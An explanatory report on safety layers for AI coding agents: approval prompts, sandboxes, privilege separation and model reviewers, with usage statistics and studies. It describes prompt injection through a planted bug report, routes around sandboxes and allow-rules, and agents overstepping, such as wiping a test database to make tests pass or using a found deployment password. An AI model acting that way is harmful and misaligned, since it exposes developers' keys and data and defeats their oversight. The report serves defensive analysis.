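# Layers that limit what AI coding agents can do, and whether their safety is worth their cost

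## Why coding agents need limits, and what limits cost

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and calls outside services, sometimes taking dozens of steps on a single instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Such an agent often works on the developer's own computer and through the developer's accounts, so a bad step can delete files, leak a password or publish broken code. Vendors and researchers have therefore built layers that can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. Some ask a person for permission, some confine the agent to part of the machine, and others check each step against rules or have another model review it. All of them have drawbacks for the developer. Whether the added safety outweighs those drawbacks has to be measured, and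 much of the measuring is done by companies that sell the agents.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a small library for handling dates. Anyone can report a fault on the project's public issue list, and a stranger has reported that the library crashes on 29 February. The developer starts a coding agent in the project's folder and types "fix issue 212".

On its own, a language model "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI puts it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* both use the word "harness" for the program around the model. The harness assembles the model's context (all the text the model receives), offers it tools, and authorises and runs its tool calls, which are structured requests such as "read this file" or "run this command".

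Anthropic documents the loop that follows. The harness sends the model the developer's request, together with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the history so far. The model answers with text, with tool calls, or with both. The harness runs the calls it permits and adds the results to the context, and the model produces its next answer from the longer text. For the date library the turns might go like this:

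1. The model calls a tool to fetch issue 212. The harness runs the call, and the stranger's report enters the context.
2. The model requests a run of the test suite. The output shows one failure.
3. The model requests the date parser and its test file. The harness returns their contents.
4. The model edits the parser and requests the tests again. They pass.
5. The model answers in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

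When the harness refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as the call's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a refusal doesn't necessarily make the task fail, and it can lead the model to look for another way to reach the same goal.

Each command in the example runs with the developer's privileges. Anthropic describes what Claude Code can run in the terminal as "Any command you could run". The test run in turn 2 needs a few source files, but its process can read every file the developer can read and use the logins stored on the machine. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose agents people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, also run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every stage inside these agents shares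 those privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one part.

Vendors have begun to turn limits on by default. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off. On a local machine, it also starts in a sandbox, where the operating system enforces limits that typically confine the agent to the current project. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Without these layers, an agent would have all of the user's permissions.

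Developers can undo only some of the damage an agent does. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic says this covers only file changes. The saved copies can't restore a remote database the agent has altered or reverse a deployment.

### Three ways the loop goes wrong

The stranger's report might follow the description of the crash with an instruction for any AI agent to upload the developer's key files "to help reproduce the bug". This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. It works because the report and the developer's request end up in the same context, and the model may treat either as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues list other places where such text can enter, including retrieved documents, tool output and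 the agent's stored memory.

Even without an attacker, a coding agent can take overeager actions, which serve the task the developer set but go beyond what the developer authorised. For example, if tests fail because a shared test database holds old records, the agent might wipe the database to make the tests pass. Or it might find a deployment password and use it to put the corrected library into production.

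An agent can also make a mistake while taking a permitted kind of action. For example, when asked to clear out a build folder, it might write a delete command with the wrong path and remove the source code in a neighboring folder. People make such mistakes too, but they usually work more slowly.

In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock makes a coarser division between a model manipulated by injected content and one that produces an unsafe action unprompted. He concludes that an instruction such as "do not access production" can shape an agent's behaviour but cannot enforce a limit on it. He was writing for Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network control he recommends. His argument does not depend on the product, however, because an attacker's text can contradict the instruction in the same context.

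A layer's value depends on whether it has to stop accidents or attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may make accidents as rare as the designer likes, yet have little value against a systematic attack. For example, a rule that refuses the usual delete command will catch a careless deletion, but a planted instruction can get around it by asking the agent for a short script that deletes the files another way. A single safety score averaged over accidents and attacks would hide this difference.

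### Older ideas the layers reuse

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information, and three of them appear in nearly everything people have since built for coding agents.

Least privilege means giving a program only the authority its present task needs. For issue 212, that might be permission to read the report, write in the library's folder and run its tests. It is hard to know this list beforehand. Silverlock notes that an organisation may review its employees' permissions once a quarter, whereas agents that run for minutes need a grant for each task. He adds that people may write these grants too broadly to avoid support tickets.

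Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Mediation here means passing an action through a separate component that can allow, change or refuse it before it takes effect. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the facts behind the check may have changed. Developers who pre-approve commands rely on an earlier check in the same way. Anthropic offers `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, as an example of a trusted command worth allowing in advance. But it runs whatever script the project's configuration file names, and an agent with permission to edit the project can edit that file.

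A check on tool calls also can't monitor what a program does after it starts, so Silverlock proposes a second checkpoint on the network. The checks are themselves software, and each new layer adds code that can fail. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code, in categories that include missing isolation and missing authorisation.

Saltzer and Schroeder counted psychological acceptability among the conditions of security, meaning that people must find a protection easy enough to apply routinely and correctly. Friction therefore makes a protection less convenient and, past some point, less safe. Silverlock argues that approving every step leads to "fatigue and reflexive clicking", known as approval fatigue. He gives no data, and studies of how people actually answer such prompts are better evidence.

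#### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing records were lost.

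No check had failed. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, but no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A coding agent that has read issue 212 is in much the same position. It uses the developer's authority to act on a mixture of the developer's words and a stranger's, and nothing in the resulting command reliably shows which words led to it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an "unforgeable ticket" proving the holder's right to a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give. In the bug-fix example, an agent with tickets only for the library's folder and its test runner could not follow a planted instruction to read the developer's keys.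 It could still follow one to put a back door in the library, because it needs the ticket for that folder to fix the bug.

Tymshare's engineers first tried patching the old rules. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last counted, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". His firm built a capability-based operating system, so he had a stake in the argument, but anyone who has maintained a long permissions file will recognise the complaint.

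#### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Privilege separation splits a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few privileges and a small separate part has the rest. The standard example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Originally, the process that handled each incoming connection ran with the machine's highest privileges throughout, so one exploitable bug could give a stranger full control of the machine.

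*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) split that process in two. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic, and before login it can reach only an empty folder in the file system. For anything that needs more rights, it must ask a privileged monitor, which accepts a short list of requests that changes with the stage of the login. At the start only two kinds of request are valid, and an invalid one makes the monitor shut down. The child never receives the server's private key. It sends the monitor a value to sign and gets back the signature.

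The team examined five serious flaws in OpenSSH and the libraries it used, some of which came to light only after they had built the split. They concluded that the split would have stopped an attacker from gaining the machine's highest privileges in all five cases. About two thirds of the code now ran without special privilege, so they inferred that two thirds of future bugs would not give an attacker those privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code.

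Splitting OpenSSH required changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines of code and adding roughly 3,000 new ones. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, a difference within the measurement error. Users saw no new prompts. OpenSSH has since made the split mandatory.

Coding agents are unlikely to get as good a trade-off. A login server performs only a few privileged operations, which its programmers can list in advance, while fixing a bug may require almost any command. Provos and colleagues also acknowledge that after login, the child process holds all the rights of the user who logged in. Their design protects the machine from a hijacked login process, but the process can still reach that user's own files and accounts, which are what most need protection when the process is a coding agent.

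### Counting costs and benefits

A layer can impose four kinds of cost. The first is interruptions, when a person has to stop and answer a question. The second is blocked legitimate work, which includes the harmless steps a layer refuses and the tasks that fail as a result. Silverlock concedes that a broad policy in his own design would deny benign activity along with malicious activity. The third is delay and computing cost, which come from slower commands and extra model calls. The fourth is setup and upkeep, the hours spent writing rules and fixing them when the project changes. These hours are the easiest cost to leave out because they fall outside any single task.

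The benefits of limits are fewer successful attacks and fewer or smaller accidents. For example, a sandbox that confines a mistaken deletion to one folder doesn't prevent the mistake, but the developer may lose only an hour of work rather than everything on the disk.

Four fractions put numbers on much of this:

- False block rate = harmless actions the layer refuses ÷ all harmless actions the agent proposes.
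- Miss rate = dangerous actions the layer lets through ÷ all dangerous actions the agent proposes.
- Attack success rate = attack attempts that achieve their harmful effect ÷ all attack attempts in the test.
- Task completion = legitimate tasks the agent finishes correctly with the layer in place ÷ all legitimate tasks it attempts.

In an invented trial, an agent proposes 1,000 actions over 50 tasks, 980 of them harmless and 20 dangerous. The layer refuses 49 harmless actions and lets 4 dangerous ones through, so its false block rate is 49/980, or 5%, and its miss rate is 4/20, or 20%. Of its 65 refusals, 49, or about three-quarters, are of harmless actions. Because harmless actions are so much more common, most of the refusals a developer sees will be mistakes even if the layer is fairly accurate.

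We can't tell from the 5% refusal rate alone how many tasks will fail. If each task takes about twenty actions and refusals fall at random, only about 36% of tasks (0.95 to the power of 20) would have no refusals. Agents often find another way after a refusal, so the share of tasks that fail may be much smaller than the remaining 64%. Measuring the loss requires running the same tasks with and without the layer. If the agent finishes 45 of 50 tasks without the layer and 40 with it, task completion falls from 90% to 80%.

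The miss rate is an equally poor stand-in for the attack success rate. If testers plant instructions in 25 issues, and 10 of the attacks work without the layer but only 2 with it, the attack success rate drops from 40% to 8%. An attack that needs several dangerous actions in a row may fail at any of them. But an attacker who can retry one dangerous action ten times against a 20% miss rate has about an 89% chance of getting it through at least once, if the tries are independent. A layer that refuses everything scores zero on both measures while the agent completes no work, so a security figure means little without the task completion rate from the same test.

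Six kinds of layer recur in current products and research, and real systems combine them. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's staff using a sandbox, a model reviewer (a separate language-model call that determines whether an action may run) and a network policy that requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar site. Without such a setup, Codex's approval requests go to the user by default.

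| Layer | Where it sits in the loop | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Between the proposed tool call and its execution | The developer, one request at a time |
| Sandbox | Around the command while it runs | The operating system or a virtual machine, within limits someone chose beforehand |
| Credential broker | Between the agent and the service it wants to use | A separate component that holds the password or token and acts on the agent's behalf |
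| Policy check | Between the proposed tool call and its execution | Fixed rules that the developer or the organisation wrote |
| Split-model design | Where the harness builds the context and the model plans its calls | The system's designer, who settles which part may read untrusted text and which may act |
| Model reviewer | Between the proposed tool call and its execution | A separate language-model call |

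## Approval prompts and the people who answer them

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the developer answers, so it protects them only if they read the request and can tell what the requested action will do. When Claude Code launched, these prompts were almost its only defence. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue "showed up within weeks".

### From tool call to answer

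Claude Code's Manual mode lets the model read files without asking, but prompts the developer before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual is still the built-in default on Enterprise plans and for developers who connect with an API key. On other paid plans, sessions now start in auto mode, where a model, rather than the developer, reviews actions.

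Even in Manual mode, Claude Code runs some shell commands without asking. Anthropic maintains a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. When the model joins several commands into one line, Claude Code splits the line and asks for approval unless every part qualifies. It also asks when it can't parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

Suppose the agent fixing issue 212 wants to run the tests. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question with up to four answers:

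- "Yes" allows this one command.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves an allow-rule for commands that begin with `npm test`. The rule goes into a settings file and applies to every later session in the same repository.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" hands later decisions to the model reviewer.
- "No" ends the agent's turn. If the developer types a comment with the refusal, the model receives it as the reason and carries on working.

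*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before their built-in tools changed a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor made the change without asking. A developer who switches tools may therefore get far more or far fewer prompts for the same work.

### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

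An allow-rule is a text pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. In rules for Bash, the shell program that runs typed commands, `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` lets it run any command in the version-control program git. How much a rule permits depends on the program it names.

The rule `Bash(python:*)` is an extreme case because it approves every command that starts with "python", and the Python interpreter runs whatever program it receives. The agent can write that program on the command line, or save it as a script and run it in the next step. The program can delete folders, read the developer's keys, send them to a website or start other shell commands. If the agent had proposed those steps one at a time, the developer could have refused any of them. With the rule in place, Claude Code checks that the start of the command matches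 the pattern and lets it run.

Anthropic acknowledges that a separate rule against reading a secrets file does not apply to a Python script that opens the file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes rules that allow interpreters as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command, so auto mode does not apply them.

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow-rule by hand as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which can run arbitrary code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The share of active users who have in effect allowed everything is almost half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

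Developers can also skip almost all of the prompts by starting Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which puts the session in bypass mode. Rules that forbid an action still apply, and Claude Code still asks before a few drastic steps, such as deleting the whole home folder. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't reach the rest of the computer.

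In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them ran inside a container, so the figure includes both people who followed its advice to use one and people who ignored it. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is its broadest figure, and it is even harder to interpret because it counts someone who permanently approved a test run the same as someone who approved everything.

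### How to read a 97% approval rate

Anthropic's earlier telemetry showed users approving roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees a rate this high as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It contrasts this with plan mode, where the agent proposes an approach before it edits anything and users reject 39% of the proposals.

But the approval rate would also be high if most requests were harmless. In the invented trial from the previous section, 2% of the agent's actions were dangerous, so a developer who judged every request perfectly would approve 98%, and one who paid no attention could have the same rate by refusing a few at random. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that developers became less attentive, because Anthropic changed both the product and its models in between.

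The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either, because users press the same button, "No, keep planning", to reject a plan and to ask for changes. Someone who presses it may want a different design and have no safety concern. The 39% does show that Claude Code users will read and push back when the text concerns what they want built.

To measure attention to danger, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous and then count the refusals.

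### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

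Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, so human review missed 86.4% of the time. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The sampling error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but it explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. If the same holds in ordinary work, showing fewer prompts would bring refusals back to only about 17%, and most dangerous commands would still get through. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their day jobs, in which case a longer period with few prompts could help more.

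The decline is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people and doesn't show whether any one person became less careful over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

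The setting probably lowered refusals too. The code was not the testers' own, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and they could reasonably have assumed that the organisers had made the environment safe. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to launch, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless requests that testers refused, so readers can't calculate a human false block rate from it.

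For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch a dangerous command on their own machines. Even if the true rate were two or three times higher, developers answering prompts would still miss most dangerous commands.

### 290 reports of misused files

Public reports of damage come from people who did have something to lose. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were fault reports on GitHub, a site where developers host code. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The team left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

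Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody was checking the agent's requests. In 31, including a few of those 80, the user had approved a request without enough information to judge it. One prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains.

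The prompts can be hard to read even when nothing is hidden. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one that Codex displayed after a user asked it to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a line of shell code that tested whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to skip future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can change.

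Reading the prompts more closely would not have prevented much of this. Users who had turned prompts off had nothing to read, and `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether the script is harmless or malicious. A developer could open the script before approving it, but doing so for every command would use up much of the time the agent saves. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response, lets the command run and holds back its changes for later review. It interrupts when a program tries to read something sensitive, such as the developer's login key, and shows the developer the name of the file instead of a line of code.

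A prompt can also stay off after the reason for switching it off has passed. One Cursor user disabled the tool's delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 290 reports don't give a failure rate for human review. People publish disasters but rarely write up the sessions in which they refused a bad command, and nobody knows how many sessions there were in total. The causes also overlap, since the model contributed to 168 cases and the harness to 218. The collection does show that some users lost work, often permanently, after they had stopped checking. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases were unrecoverable.

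### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers between June and August, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default.

Most respondents said they check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected ones. In addition, 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. But a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when a delivery was three hours away.

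Skimming routine requests and slowing down for risky ones is sensible, as long as the risky ones stand out. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that people often miss even a clearly dangerous command, and a command like `python3 setup.py` does not look dangerous.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded the rest as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and outside services, so these developers too were more careful when the risk was obvious.

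Developers who closely reviewed their agents' code were about as likely as others to approve actions without close review. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. People who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines in each file, were more careful about four of the seven action types. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That fits the damage reports, in which the prompt showed a command and users had to guess its effects.

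In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. A survey taken at one point in time can't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but this one gives little support to the idea that warnings and training would fix the problem.

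Both studies rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people tend to report more diligence than they practise. Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much scrutiny can be reasonable, so their 64% is not a count of mistakes. They didn't ask about allow-rules, which approve many routine requests automatically.

In Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. The experiment compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules that participants wrote in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results for the 113 participants, the self-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their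 rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them as prompts, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. No attacker was involved, so prompts appear to be weak against overeager agents as well as against planted instructions.

Refusing a request covers one action, but the person may have wanted to rule out the whole approach. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new route respected the limits they had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for refusing an action and refusing an approach.

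### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may still be paying attention, but by interrupting the agent rather than approving each step. Anthropic's research from early 2026, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new Claude Code users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from the same study that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions.

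Resilient Cyber saw this as a deliberate change of strategy, in which people let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, judged that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Part of the rise may also come from counting interruptions per turn, because an agent that no longer stops for permission can do more in a single turn, which leaves more to interrupt.

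Developers seem to interrupt coding agents mainly to keep the task on course. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting suits errors that build up over several minutes and that the developer can reverse, but an agent can delete something or leak a password in a second, before anyone watching has reacted.

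Anthropic concedes that this style of oversight can also fail. The user needs enough skill and attention to notice the agent drifting, which becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

Interrupting an agent takes less of a developer's time than approving its actions. Anthropic says prompts demand "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. A developer who got 200 and spent ten seconds reading each would spend 33 minutes on them, and the agent would also have to wait whenever the developer was busy elsewhere. Anthropic found that putting Claude Code in a sandbox removed 84% of prompts, which would leave 32 of the 200 and about five minutes of reading.

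With so few prompts left, the wording of each could matter more. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how. Wu and colleagues suspect that previewing an action's effects would lead to better decisions, but they leave that for others to test. For now, the closest available evidence on how people respond before they have seen many prompts is the early-session result from the 1,053 testers, about 83% of whom still said yes.

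## Sandboxes for files, processes and network

A sandbox's limits hold whatever a script does, so it matters less that a developer can't tell from an approval prompt what `python3 setup.py` will do. Codex starts in a sandbox by default on a local machine, while Claude Code's is off until the developer or an administrator turns it on.

### One command inside the boundary

Suppose the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and the agent fixing issue 212 runs `npm test`. On a Mac, Claude Code runs the command under Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. The sandbox's limits apply to the test runner and every process it starts, directly or indirectly.

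By default, these processes can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. If a test script tries to delete the developer's photos, the operating system blocks the deletion and the script gets an error. The sandbox also blocks changes to some files inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings and git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. A command that could edit those files could plant code to run later, outside the sandbox. Codex also protects its settings folder and git's folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

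A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine outside the sandbox. If the test suite tries to download a table of time zones, the proxy compares the host's name with the egress allowlist, the list of destinations that sandboxed code may reach. Anthropic ships this list empty, so in Manual mode the first request to any host brings up a prompt. If the developer refuses, the download fails and the model receives the name of the blocked host.

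### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that this includes the developer's SSH keys, which open connections to other machines, and the file holding their Amazon cloud credentials. The instruction planted in issue 212 could therefore still get the agent to read the keys, and without a network limit, one more command would upload them.

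A network limit without file limits fails less directly. An agent that can write anywhere can add a command to the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time that happens, the command runs outside the sandbox with full network access and uploads the keys. Claude Code has a setting that removes the file limits but keeps the network limits, and Anthropic recommends it only for work that the developer trusts not to widen its own access.

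The sandbox must also limit network access in a way that programs can't ignore. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first attempt at OpenAI that didn't need administrator rights. It changed the settings that programs read at startup so that web traffic went to a dead address, and it put dummy copies of the remote-login tools ahead of the real ones. This kept many ordinary tools off the network, but any program that opened its own connection got through.

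OpenAI rebuilt the Codex sandbox to rely on the Windows firewall. The firewall couldn't single out the agent's commands while they ran under the developer's account, so Codex now creates separate accounts to run them. Setup requires administrator rights.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Seatbelt and bubblewrap restrict ordinary processes on the developer's own system. A container packages a program with its own files and tools, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine still has to break through the software that runs it. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than virtual machines for this reason, but doesn't rank Seatbelt against either because the ranking depends on which attacks are considered.

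Anthropic uses all three kinds of sandbox. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container hardened with gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the program and the kernel. Claude Code uses the process sandbox. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine because its users are less likely to understand shell commands and so can't be expected to judge when to allow exceptions.

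*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the most useful comparison of start-up times. It comes from outside the big vendors but isn't neutral, because Wang's company develops Sandlock, the process sandbox that the paper presents. The paper puts Sandlock's start-up time at about 6 milliseconds, against 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (a stripped-down virtual machine), 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container that runs without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng ran Sandlock and Docker on their own workstation. All the figures are approximate, and their order matters more than the exact values.

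Whether a developer would notice the startup delay depends on how often the sandbox starts. If an agent opened a new sandbox for each of 50 commands, the delays would total 1.5 seconds at 30 milliseconds per start, or 15 seconds at 300. A container that stays open for the whole session adds the 300 milliseconds only once.

These times also cover only starting the sandbox, not loading the packages and data the work needs. *Readie* (2026) attributes the long start-up times of hosted sandboxes to this loading. For example, a script that uses the data-analysis package pandas can't run until pandas is loaded. Readie avoids some of this loading by starting from saved snapshots, and in a test on 15,000 scripts it cut both start-up time and total time.

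| | Process sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example | Claude Code | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Cowork |
| Approximate start-up, from Wang and Zheng | 6 to 30 ms | 200 to 300 ms | 100 ms for a stripped-down one; a full one takes longer |
| What a hijacked agent can still reach | The project, most readable files on the machine, allowed hosts | Whatever is in the container or connected to it, allowed hosts | Connected folders and services, allowed hosts |
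| What tends to break | Docker, database clients, some command-line tools | Tools missing from the container, a second sandbox inside it | Use of the developer's existing tools, security monitoring |

Even the strongest sandbox doesn't protect what the agent needs inside it. As Anthropic points out, an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and one that can write to the project can damage the code. A back door in the date library is therefore still possible in all three environments.

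Sandboxes can also interfere with each other. Codex's Linux sandbox may not start inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container instead. Malicious code in a project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for repositories the developer trusts.

Stronger isolation is often a poor fit for coding. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine from Microsoft, and accepted that it provided much stronger isolation than the alternatives. He rejected it because Codex has to work on the developer's real files with the developer's real tools, and the virtual machine would need its own setup and a way to access both. It also isn't available on home editions of Windows. Another Windows feature, AppContainer, offered a firm boundary too, but it only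 suits programs whose access needs are known in advance, which a coding agent's are not.

Anthropic found that the established isolation software held across its three products, while parts its engineers had built around it failed. But isolation did fail in laboratories' own evaluations in 2026, including one at OpenAI that Prasakis cites.

### When a virtual machine gets in the way

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can result in an exception. In Cowork's first design, nothing outside the virtual machine could make such an exception.

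But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's system and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and had broken when it was updated. Some also needed a database or another program on the user's computer.

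Anthropic says moving the loop has minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent runs. Anthropic is judging its own change and gives no test results with the claim. The add-on programs now run like any other software on the user's computer, so Cowork's safety depends more on which ones the user or an administrator installs.

Companies that evaluated Cowork also pointed out that the virtual machine hides the agent's activity from endpoint detection software, which many of them install to watch each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of this activity afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A virtual machine may therefore reduce the harm an agent can do but make an attack in progress harder to notice.

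OpenAI (2026) uses both endpoint software and Codex's logs to monitor Codex on its own staff's computers. The endpoint software raises an alert about a suspicious event, and the logs then show the user's original request, the approval decisions and any connection the network policy blocked. An AI system reads these first and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI doesn't report how many incidents this catches or how many false alarms it produces.

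### Fewer prompts inside a boundary

Sandboxes can also save developers time by reducing permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% cut in Claude Code's prompts, based on "our internal usage", but doesn't give the number of users, the period or the kind of work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* repeats the figure and credits it to the company, so it isn't a second measurement. Anthropic's engineers may also find the sandbox easier to configure than its customers do, because their colleagues built it.

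Without a sandbox, Claude Code has to ask before running most commands because it can't determine from their text what they will do. A sandbox reduces the need to ask because the operating system limits the damage a command can do. Claude Code's sandbox has an auto-allow mode, which runs most commands inside the boundary without a prompt, and a regular mode, which enforces the same limits but keeps the usual prompts.

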